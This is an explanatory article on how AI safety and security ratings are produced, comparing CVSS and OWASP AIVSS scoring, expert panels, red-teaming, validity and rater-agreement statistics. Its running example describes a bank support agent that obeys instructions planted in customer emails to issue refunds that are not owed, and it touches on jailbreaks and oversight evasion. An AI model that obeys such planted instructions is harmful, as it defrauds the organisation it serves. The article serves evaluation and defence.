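# Rating the safety and security of AI systems: scoring rubrics, expert judgement and red-teaming

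## What a safety rating is and how to test one

A safety or security rating of an AI system is a score, grade or rank that represents how safe or secure the system is. Safety concerns the harm the system may cause, and security concerns its resistance to people who try to misuse or subvert it. Caban (2026) observes in *Measurement Without Validity* that companies use such scores to justify deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims that they comply with regulations.

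Raters have three main ways to produce a safety rating. They can score the system against a rubric, a written list of criteria with rules for turning observations into scores. They can show the evidence to a panel of experts and ask each expert for a grade. Or they can red-team the system, which means attacking it and counting the attacks that succeed. All three methods produce a number or letter, and two of these results can seem to contradict each other even when neither is wrong.

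### One support agent, rated three ways

Suppose a bank connects a language model to its support inbox. The agent reads each customer's email, looks up the account, writes a reply, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. An engineer then notices that the agent sometimes obeys instructions a stranger has planted in an email, an attack called prompt injection. With the right wording, the stranger can get a refund for a purchase that never happened.

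An analyst with a rubric would answer a fixed set of questions about that weakness, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attack needs a stolen password, and how much the attacker can take or change. A published formula then turns the answers into a number, say 8 out of 10. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, works this way, and AIVSS adds factors for AI agents to it. The analyst may never run the agent, since a good description of the flaw is enough.

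A panel would instead get a folder containing design documents, earlier test results, a log of incidents, and the bank's rules on when a member of staff must approve a payment. Each specialist reads the folder and gives a grade, and the organiser combines the grades into something like a C+ with a page of reasons. The AI Safety Index grades AI companies in roughly this way. A panel can consider things that no formula has a field for, such as whether the bank's fraud team would notice a hundred small refunds.

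Red-teamers attack the system itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises them to start with a threat model, which describes who the attackers are and what aims, access and resources they have. One of its examples, an office assistant that can send email and see private company data, is similar to the bank's agent. Attackers try to manipulate the assistant with hidden instructions. CSET also compares red-teaming to a break-in test at a bank vault. If the bank gives its testers only lockpicks, they test the doors but not whether someone could persuade a clerk to open the vault.

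For the support agent, the testers would write hostile emails to a copy of the system connected to fake accounts, and look for refunds that the bank did not owe. They would hand over a log of what they sent and what happened, and usually an attack success rate, such as 3% for twelve successes in 400 attempts. The log lets other people check the result. The rate is easier to compare, but CSET warns that it hides the variation between individual prompts and responses. Even a single success is a finding, because it proves that the vulnerability exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that much red-teaming aims only for such an "existence proof".

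### What the grade is a grade of

So the bank has an 8 out of 10, a C+ and a 3%. These do not conflict, because they belong to different things.

The 8 is the score for a single weakness. It helps the bank decide what to repair first, but it doesn't measure how many other weaknesses the agent has. An agent with one severe flaw may well be safer than one with thirty mild flaws.

The 3% describes an application, which consists of the model, its instructions, its refund tool, the $200 cap and any checks the bank runs on payments. Without the refund tool, the same emails could not cost the bank a refund, even though the model would be unchanged. The model can be rated separately, and the bank probably rents it from a developer that has published its own safety scores. The C+ could be a grade for the application or for a company, depending on what was in the folder. A grade for the developer reflects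 its policies, staffing and record, but not how carefully the bank uses the model.

The most common mistake here is confusing the model with the application. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their main example is the phishing email, which asks the reader to click a link because of an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model is never shown, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that most safety questions can't be answered until someone specifies a context of use, with exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim,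 arguing that some safeguards make sense inside the model and others belong in the system or its surroundings. That seems right, but it doesn't justify treating a model's score as an application's score.

The software around a model, which engineers call its harness or scaffold, supplies instructions, tools and memory and decides what the model may do. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) distinguishes tests of model safety, which examine a model and its output, from tests of agent safety, which examine a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Since 2024, much more direct evidence has come from experiments that keep the model the same and change the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests six models on largely the same items, both directly and through three scaffolds, and argues that safety may not carry over from one configuration to another. *HarnessRisk*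 (2026) tests 14 pairings of model and harness on 128 simulated workflows and finds that the safety ranking of the models can change substantially from one harness to another. The top model on a public leaderboard might therefore rank only in the middle in a bank's own setup.

How much the harness matters also depends on the model. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, weaker models did harm under every harness, so switching harnesses helped them little, but the choice made a difference for stronger models. A harness doesn't always make a model less safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that some configurations preserved or even reduced a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. The bank therefore cannot simply subtract a standard amount from the developer's score. It has to test the agent it runs, and test again when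 the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic connecting them change.

### From "safe" to a score

Even when people at the bank know what to rate, they will understand "safe" in different ways. The fraud team thinks of stolen money, the legal department of leaked data, and the complaints desk of customers who deserved a refund and did not get one.

Social scientists have dealt with this sort of problem for decades, since "democracy" and "ideology" are no easier to define. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows their solution, which separates four levels. The top level is the background concept, which covers all the meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things one can observe. The third is the measurement instruments,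 such as annotation guidelines, scoring rules and software, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. To systematize it, they choose particular groups and then particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and they define the score as the number of times the patterns occur. They build an instrument only after that, by choosing annotators and writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples. Separating the definition from the instrument makes it easier to see which one needs fixing. A colleague may object that the list of patterns omits common slurs, which is a fault in the definition that anybody familiar with slurs can spot. If an auditor instead finds a bug that drops one of the counts from the total, the fault is in the instrument and the definition can stay as it was.

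A workable definition of "secure" for the bank's agent might be that someone who can only send email cannot get it to reveal another customer's details or pay out money the bank does not owe. The instrument could be 400 test emails, a set of fake accounts, a script that compares payments made with payments owed, and a person who checks the replies for leaks. Running it produces the 3%. The complaints desk can now see that the definition doesn't cover wrongly refused refunds, and can argue about that without reading any code.

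How far the 3% generalises also depends on where the 400 emails came from. Wallach and colleagues stress that both the population and the way of sampling from it matter here. If two testers wrote all the emails, 3% describes the agent's record against those two testers. Chouldechova and colleagues ask red-teamers to write down in advance what counts as a success, which attack goals are of interest and how common each is, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, start earlier, with how the system is used. Their worksheet asks for the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the metrics. Specialists from US financial firms supplied six use cases, including support for call-centre staff, and the team used a language model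 and human reviewers to expand these into 107 test scenarios.

Precision alone is of little use, though. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Two raters would never disagree about which responses met this definition, but the resulting score would have nothing to do with safety.

Rubrics and panels depend on the same steps, but the steps are easier to miss because a rubric already contains someone else's definition and each expert on a panel may use their own without stating it. Wallach and colleagues describe a similar case in two well-known tests for stereotyping. The paid annotators had only a loose definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

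### Validity

Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what its makers say it measures. No single statistic can establish it, so researchers assess it from several angles, using evidence and argument.

A test has content validity if its items cover the whole concept and nothing else. A published study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities that OpenAI's policy supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts and judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. Much of the reported success may therefore have been a model answering ordinary questions. A test can also leave out part of the concept. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions,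 none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. The bank faces a similar risk if it uses a generic set of attacks. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) use a banking chatbot to argue that prompts from outside banking can make the success rate misleading.

Construct validity, the broadest of these ideas, is whether the score supports claims about the concept at all. The evidence for it is that the score correlates with other sound measures of the same concept and does not correlate with things that ought to be unrelated. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking benchmark, so the benchmark did not measure only skill at booking flights. The bank could make the same mistake, because an agent that never issues any refund would get a perfect score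 on a test for fraudulent refunds.

Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts outcomes that matter outside the test. The bank could rate each new version of its agent and then count the fraudulent refunds per 10,000 emails over the next three months. If versions with better ratings don't make fewer fraudulent refunds, the rating has failed, however sensible it looked. Predictive evidence is probably the most valuable kind of evidence about a safety rating and the hardest to collect. A bank with four versions and a few dozen frauds will have little data, and for rare disasters there may be no outcomes to compare with the ratings.

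Many language-model benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 of these benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

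### Agreement between raters

A rating is not much use if it depends on who gave it, so the next check is to have two people rate the same material. Suppose two raters at the bank independently label each of the same 100 agent responses as harmful or safe.

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: harmful** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **First rater: safe** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
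| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the raters give the same label. Here it is (5 + 85) / 100, or 90%. A high figure can be misleading because most responses are safe, and two raters who label nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ to expect if each rater had handed out the same number of labels at random:

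$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Each rater called 10% of the responses harmful and 90% safe. By chance they would both say "harmful" 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time and both say "safe" 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{0.18} = 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend interpreting kappa in terms of disagreements. The raters disagreed on 10 responses, where random labelling would have produced 18 disagreements, so they avoided slightly less than half of the disagreements expected by chance.

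Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a measure for the rare category alone, called positive agreement. It divides the number of cases that both raters flagged by the average number that each flagged, which gives 5 / 10 = 0.50. The same calculation for "safe" gives 0.94. At least one rater called 15 responses harmful, but both raters agreed on only 5 of those. Since the bank is paying to find harmful responses, the figure that should concern it is the 0.50, which "90% agreement" does not show.

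Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the raters again disagree on 10 responses out of 100, but now agree that 45 are harmful and 45 are safe, agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. Statisticians call the low value in the lopsided case the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) concludes that kappas can't be reliably compared between studies, because the mix of cases affects the value so strongly. The name "kappa" also covers more than one formula. Bean and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.524 when two reviewers each coded a sample of 46 of the papers, but they used the Brennan–Prediger version, which assumes that chance spreads labels evenly over the categories. On the bank's 100 responses, that version gives 0.80 instead of 0.44.

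Krippendorff's alpha turns the calculation around and works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is about 0.45 for the bank's table, almost the same as kappa, but it can be used in more situations. Cohen's kappa needs two fixed raters who both label every item, whereas alpha allows any number of raters, missing ratings and any type of scale. If five experts grade systems from A to F and some skip a few, alpha can still be calculated, and it can treat A versus F as a bigger disagreement than A versus B.

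The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the things rated:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between the systems}}{\text{variance between the systems} + \text{unwanted variance}}$$

Two versions of the intraclass correlation treat a consistently harsh rater differently. Say one expert scores three systems 4, 6 and 8, and a harsher colleague scores them 2, 4 and 6. The consistency version ignores the constant gap and gives a perfect 1. The absolute-agreement version counts the gap as error. The variance between the systems is 4 and the variance between the two experts is 2, so the result is 4 / 6, or 0.67. The gap doesn't matter if the bank only wants to know which system is best, but if it has set a pass mark of 5, the middle system passes with the first expert and fails with the second.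 Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise reporting both versions when raters differ systematically. A real study would need far more than three systems. Geijer and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 30 observations and three raters, which a panel cannot meet if it gives only a handful of companies one overall grade each.

An old but still quoted scale from behavioural science would label the bank's 0.44 "moderate". Caban thinks it is a mistake to apply that scale to AI judges and proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where the score is used to decide on deployment or legal compliance. The upper two are one researcher's proposals, but the bank's 0.44 is well below all three. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no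 agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the share across the field could be lower.

Agreement between raters also doesn't show that a rating is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a test can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover. If the bank's guidelines told both raters to ignore refunds under $50, they might agree perfectly, but their rating would not account for a thief who stole $49 at a time.

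### Four questions for any method

Before the bank relies on a rubric, a panel or a red team, it can put the same four questions to each.

- **Validity:** if the rating improves, do fewer customers and fewer dollars come to harm?
- **Agreement:** if a second analyst, panel or red team started from the same evidence or the same agent, how close would its result come to the first?
- **Cost:** how much staff time, specialist pay and computing does one rating take, and can the bank afford another each time it changes the agent?
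- **Consistency over time:** if nobody touches the agent between March and September, does it get the same rating in both months? Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate belongs to the session that produced it, and they suggest averaging over repeated runs. Panels change members and rubrics change versions. Unless the bank knows how far its rating drifts on an unchanged agent, it cannot tell whether a better score in September means a safer agent.

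## Scoring a single weakness with a public rubric

A public rubric lets analysts working separately score a flaw by the same rules. Many organisations use CVSS for this. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and raises it based on what the affected AI agent can do, so the bank's analyst has to score the flaw with CVSS first.

### From answers to a CVSS score

The rules for version 4.0 are in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). FIRST is a US non-profit that helps teams who respond to computer security incidents. Its system asks eleven basic questions about a flaw, and an analyst might answer them like this for the bank's refund flaw:

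| Question | Answer for the refund flaw | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from? | Anywhere on the internet | AV:N |
| Must the attacker defeat a security measure? | No | AC:L |
| Does the attack depend on special conditions? | No | AT:N |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | An ordinary customer account | PR:L |
| Must another person do something? | No | UI:N |
| Does the agent leak secrets? | No | VC:N |
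| Can the attacker falsify anything? | A little, up to $200 at a time | VI:L |
| Does the agent stop working? | No | VA:N |
| Do other systems suffer in any of those three ways? | No | SC:N, SI:N, SA:N |

The codes written in a row form a vector string. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the string with it, so that readers can see where the score came from. This string scores 5.3, well below the 8 the bank might have guessed. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

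A CVSS calculator scores a flaw by looking up which group of similar flaws it belongs to, rather than by adding up the answers. There are about 15 million possible combinations of answers, counting the optional questions about threats and surroundings, and FIRST sorted them into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared examples from the groups, and FIRST used their comparisons to rank the groups from mildest to most severe. The experts also helped decide where in the ranking each band should begin, and FIRST spread the groups in each band over that band's scores. The worst combination in a group gets the group's full score, and milder ones score slightly less, depending on how far they are from the worst one and how much lower the next group scores. A CVSS score is therefore based on how experts ranked a type of flaw, not on measured damage.

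Some answers therefore matter much more than others. The refund flaw is already in the lowest groups for impact, so the calculator deducts nothing for impact. If the same emails could also extract a few minor customer details, the score would still be 5.3. But if anyone could open an account at this bank in a minute, the analyst should answer that the attacker needs no prior access, which would move the flaw into a more severe group.

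These eleven answers give only the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case wherever the software might run. FIRST strongly recommends adding two sets of optional answers, one on whether anybody is exploiting the flaw yet and one on the system's surroundings, such as local safeguards and how much the organisation depends on the system. Any optional answer left blank counts as the worst case. Vendors and public databases usually publish only the base score, because only the organisation running the system can answer the rest. Even a complete CVSS score leaves out the number of customers affected and the money lost, which would probably be a bank's first concerns, because FIRST treats them as outside the scope of CVSS.

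CVSS is also poorly suited to attacks that work only some of the time. The question about security measures explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The question about special conditions does cover attacks that may need several launches, but FIRST's examples are cases such as winning a race between two processes, not a language model that follows the instructions in some emails but not others. Neither question lets a scorer record a figure like the red team's 3%.

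### The extra points for agents

AIVSS comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and no later version had appeared by early December.

OWASP's argument for a separate score begins with SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. Suppose CVSS gives it 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP calls it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor without asking anyone. The general idea seems right, because an agent's tools, memory and freedom to act affect how much an attacker can achieve with a given flaw.

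AIVSS measures those powers with ten factors. Each factor scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial or limited, and 1 if fully present. The table shows how a lenient and a strict analyst might score the bank's agent.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | a person approves every action | the agent acts alone in production or critical systems | 0.5 | 1 |
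| Tools | it has read-only tools or none | it has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | it takes only structured inputs | ordinary text directly drives its tools | 1 | 1 |
| Context | it takes no account of its surroundings | broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | it follows fixed rules | its behaviour varies a lot and the guards are weak | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | staff can trace every step | staff can't trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
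| Persistence | it has no memory | it remembers across sessions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Identity | it uses one fixed account | it can take on other roles as it runs | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | it works alone | it works in a complex network of agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | its set-up never changes | it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **3.5** | **5.0** |

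Both analysts can defend their answers. OWASP gives half a point for autonomy if the agent acts alone only in "non-critical" matters, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a $200 refund is critical. They can also disagree about whether the payment checks count as strict guardrails, or whether an email thread counts as memory. Studies of CVSS have found similar disagreements among people who score flaws professionally.

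The score is then

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

where $C$ is the CVSS score, $F$ is the factor sum, $T$ is the threat multiplier and $M$ is the mitigation factor. The part in the middle is the uplift. It takes the gap between the CVSS score and 10 and fills a share of it that grows with the agent's powers.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are written in plain language, so it takes little work to turn a demonstration into a real attack. The multiplier applies only to the uplift, so a purely theoretical flaw keeps its full CVSS base score, which assumes by default that attacks are under way.

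The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Safeguards count as strong only if they have been validated and work consistently under real operating conditions. The default is 1.00, so an analyst has to show evidence before lowering the score.

For the bank's flaw, $C$ is 5.3 and the engineer's demonstration makes $T$ 0.97. Without any credit for safeguards, the lenient analyst gets

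$$5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.35 \times 0.97 = 6.896$$

which rounds to 6.9, or Medium. The strict analyst gets

$$5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.50 \times 0.97 = 7.580$$

or 7.6, which is High. They agree about the flaw and about seven of the ten factors, and disagree by half a point on the other three, but that is enough to change the band. If the bank fixes High flaws within a week and Medium ones within a quarter, the difference could decide how long thieves can keep collecting refunds.

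### Safeguards and the "floor"

Now suppose the bank shows that it has strong safeguards. The strict analyst multiplies the whole result by 0.67 and gets 5.1, which is lower than the original CVSS score of 5.3. OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but only the score before mitigation is guaranteed not to fall below it. The security company Spektion gives an example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a factor sum of 7, which scores 7.2 with partial safeguards. With strong safeguards it would score 5.8, also below its CVSS score.

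It's reasonable for a good safeguard to lower a score, and CVSS's own questions about surroundings can do the same. The size of the reduction is harder to defend. Scores can't exceed 10 before mitigation, so strong safeguards cap them at 6.7, which rules out both High and Critical ratings. Partial safeguards rule out Critical. The answer to one question with three options can therefore outweigh all the other answers.

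OWASP stops at 0.67 because it thinks no safeguard can eliminate the risk from an agent's powers. But in the strict analyst's calculation, strong safeguards remove 2.5 points, which is more than the 2.3 those powers added. OWASP says 0.67 is provisional. Its designers agreed on it among themselves and plan to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

The score also depends on where an analyst enters a safeguard. Suppose the bank makes a member of staff approve every refund, which might well stop most of the fraud. The lenient analyst could record this as a drop in autonomy from 0.5 to 0, which would lower the score from 6.9 to 6.7, or as a strong mitigation, which would lower it to 4.6.

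The score can also count an agent's powers twice. CVSS 4.0 already covers damage to other systems, and OWASP tells analysts to consider everything the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents when they rate that damage. The factors for tools and for multi-agent work then add points for the same connections. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent's link to internal development tools gives it the highest ratings for damage to other systems, and then a full point for each of those two factors.

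Randomness can move the two halves of the score in opposite directions. If the refund attack works on only 3% of attempts, an analyst may decide that it depends on special conditions, which lowers the CVSS score. The same unpredictability raises the AIVSS factor for non-determinism.

### Why so many scores end up near 10

The formula also squeezes scores together when an agent has many powers. Leave out mitigation and write $k$ for the share of the gap that the uplift fills, so that $k = (F/10) \times T$. Then

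$$C + (10 - C)k = 10k + (1 - k)C$$

A difference of one point in CVSS is therefore a difference of only $1 - k$ points in AIVSS. With a factor sum of 9 and the usual multiplier of 0.97, $k$ is 0.873 and the score becomes

$$8.73 + 0.127C$$

A flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 (Low) now scores 9.0 (Critical), and one with a CVSS score of 9.0 now scores 9.9, so a seven-point gap shrinks to less than one point. In such an agent, every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is Critical, so the bands would hardly help its owner decide what to fix first.

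OWASP's own examples show a milder form of this. It scores one scenario for each of its ten main risks to agents, always with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no credit for safeguards:

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
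| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

The CVSS scores span 7.3 points and all four bands from Low to Critical, while the AIVSS scores span 2.9 points, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP expects the agent factors to change the order of flaws, and tells readers to set priorities by the AIVSS ranking. In these examples only one pair changes places, with cascading failures (9.4) moving above identity impersonation (9.3). OWASP also says to treat scores within a band as equal, so that swap has no practical effect. These scenarios cover serious risks in powerful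 agents, though, and scores for a more ordinary set of flaws and agents would probably be more spread out.

The rating in the goal manipulation example also depends on a debatable half point. An attacker gradually shifts the aims of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. The rubric gives a full point to an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half a point to one that can change only its own prompts or configuration. Half a point seems closer and would make the score 6.7 and the band Medium.

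OWASP warns readers not to average AIVSS scores. The scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws without showing how much worse one is than another. A rise from 5 to 6 may not add as much harm as a rise from 9 to 10. If a bank reported that its average AIVSS score had fallen from 7.4 to 6.8, the change would have no clear meaning. The warning is sound, but it also casts doubt on the AIVSS formula, which adds ten ordinal factor scores. Adding them treats full autonomy as exactly twice as bad as partial autonomy and exactly as bad as full opacity. OWASP lists which factors matter most for each kind of risk, but the formula gives all ten the same weight.

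The individual factors may be more useful than the total. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of focusing on the underlying flaw. An analyst can tell from the factors alone which restrictions to consider, such as fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human approval.

### Can general scores tell attacks on language models apart?

AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score, so it also depends on whether CVSS can describe attacks on AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, and attacks that copy a model or poison its training data. They scored every attack with four existing systems, including CVSS. Three language models separately answered each scoring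 question, and the researchers averaged and rounded the answers and checked the reasoning behind them. They then measured how much the answers varied between attacks.

The answers varied very little, so the scores barely distinguished one attack from another. Questions with a fixed, technical set of answers, like those in CVSS, did worse than more general ones. One likely reason is that the CVSS questions cover leaked secrets, falsified data and interrupted service. A jailbreak may get a model to produce something dangerous without causing any of these in the system under attack.

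The study is suggestive, but it has some weaknesses. Averaging three sets of answers pulls unusual ones towards the middle, so the method probably removed some of the variation. Similar scores are a fault only if the attacks differ in how dangerous they are, and the study had no separate measure of damage to check this. It did test its language-model raters on nine known software flaws, and according to its table, they reproduced the official CVSS answers exactly for seven. But those flaws date from 2014 to 2019, and the official answers may have been in the models' training data. The study also predates AIVSS v0.8, so it doesn't test that version.

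Some developers have concluded that jailbreaks need their own scale. A shared scale could also settle some disputes about severity. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for them, but dispute how severe its findings are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar CVSS-style rating in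 November 2026.

Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak relative to the tools that attackers already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak, with the same model output, would score 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

### Deciding without a number

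Many practitioners object to using a general severity score to decide what to fix, because the right decision depends on who is running the software and what they use it for. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees instead. An analyst answers a few questions in order, and the answers lead through the tree to a recommended action. Newman, in *What Is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)?*, lists exploitation, impact and exposure among the questions. The four possible results are Track, Track*, Attend and Act, which range from monitoring the flaw to dealing with it urgently.

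The first question in a tree for the bank might be whether anyone is already stealing refunds. If so, and the losses are growing, the result could be Act. If the only evidence is the engineer's demonstration, the next questions could be whether strangers can reach the agent, which they can, and how much the bank could lose before its fraud team noticed. With a low daily limit on refunds, the result might be Attend. A hospital that used the same model to manage prescriptions could answer differently and reach Act.

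The company that made the software may also reach a different decision from its customers. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, says that SSVC rates the risk to whoever is making the decision. Its *What is SSVC?* gives the example of a supplier whose product contains another company's flawed component. The flaw may pose little risk to the supplier's business, even though the component's maker wants it patched as soon as possible. An organisation can redraw the tree to suit itself, but CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises keeping the standard questions and their definitions, because different teams otherwise understand the same term in slightly different ways.

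The bank can work this way and keep using CVSS. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* uses tables to turn CVSS answers directly into Low, Medium, High or Critical. CERT/CC left out numerical scores because people often misread them and then set poor priorities. OWASP is working on an SSVC method to go with AIVSS. A web tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, already lists flaws in the order to fix them, sorting first by whether an AIVSS factor is present, uncertain or not yet evaluated, and then by CVSS band.

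Decision trees still depend on judgement, and analysts can disagree about which branch to take, as they can about half a point on a score. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their language-model raters on the nine known flaws, the raters matched every official SSVC answer for only one. The researchers attributed some of the differences to attackers losing interest in certain flaws after the official assessment. The bank's rating would also be out of date if thieves discovered the refund trick the day after its analyst chose Attend.

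## How far people using a rubric agree

The bank's lenient and strict analysts scored the same flaw 6.9 and 7.6. Professionals who score ordinary software flaws disagree in much the same way. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score the same few flaws, and asked some of them to repeat the scoring nine months later.

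### 196 people, the same flaws

The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The researchers split them at random into two groups and gave each group four written descriptions of common types of flaw to score with the official online calculator for CVSS 3.1. This version has eight basic questions, and the researchers concentrated on three that experienced users had told them often cause arguments: where the attacker can strike from, whether the attack needs another person to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, which CVSS calls Scope. The results therefore describe some of the harder questions, not CVSS as a whole.

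| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where from? | Malicious PDF opened in Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Where from? | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Where from? | Intercepted connection in a banking app | Network, about 60% | 0.75 |
| Another person? | Malicious link that runs code in a browser | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
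| Another person? | Code planted in a web page | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
| Does damage spread? | Five different flaws | No, about 60% each | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The 0.75 for the banking app overstates the agreement. The answers split in similar proportions for the banking app and Acrobat, but the banking app scored higher because its split was between "any network" and "a nearby network", which the coefficient treats as closer together than Acrobat's "any network" and "local".

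The results were worst for Scope, which records whether a flaw's damage spreads. With a 60/40 split, two participants picked at random would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. In FIRST's worked examples, the damage spreads in two of the five flaws but not in the other three. Participants split about the same way on all five, so their answers depended almost not at all on which flaw they were rating.

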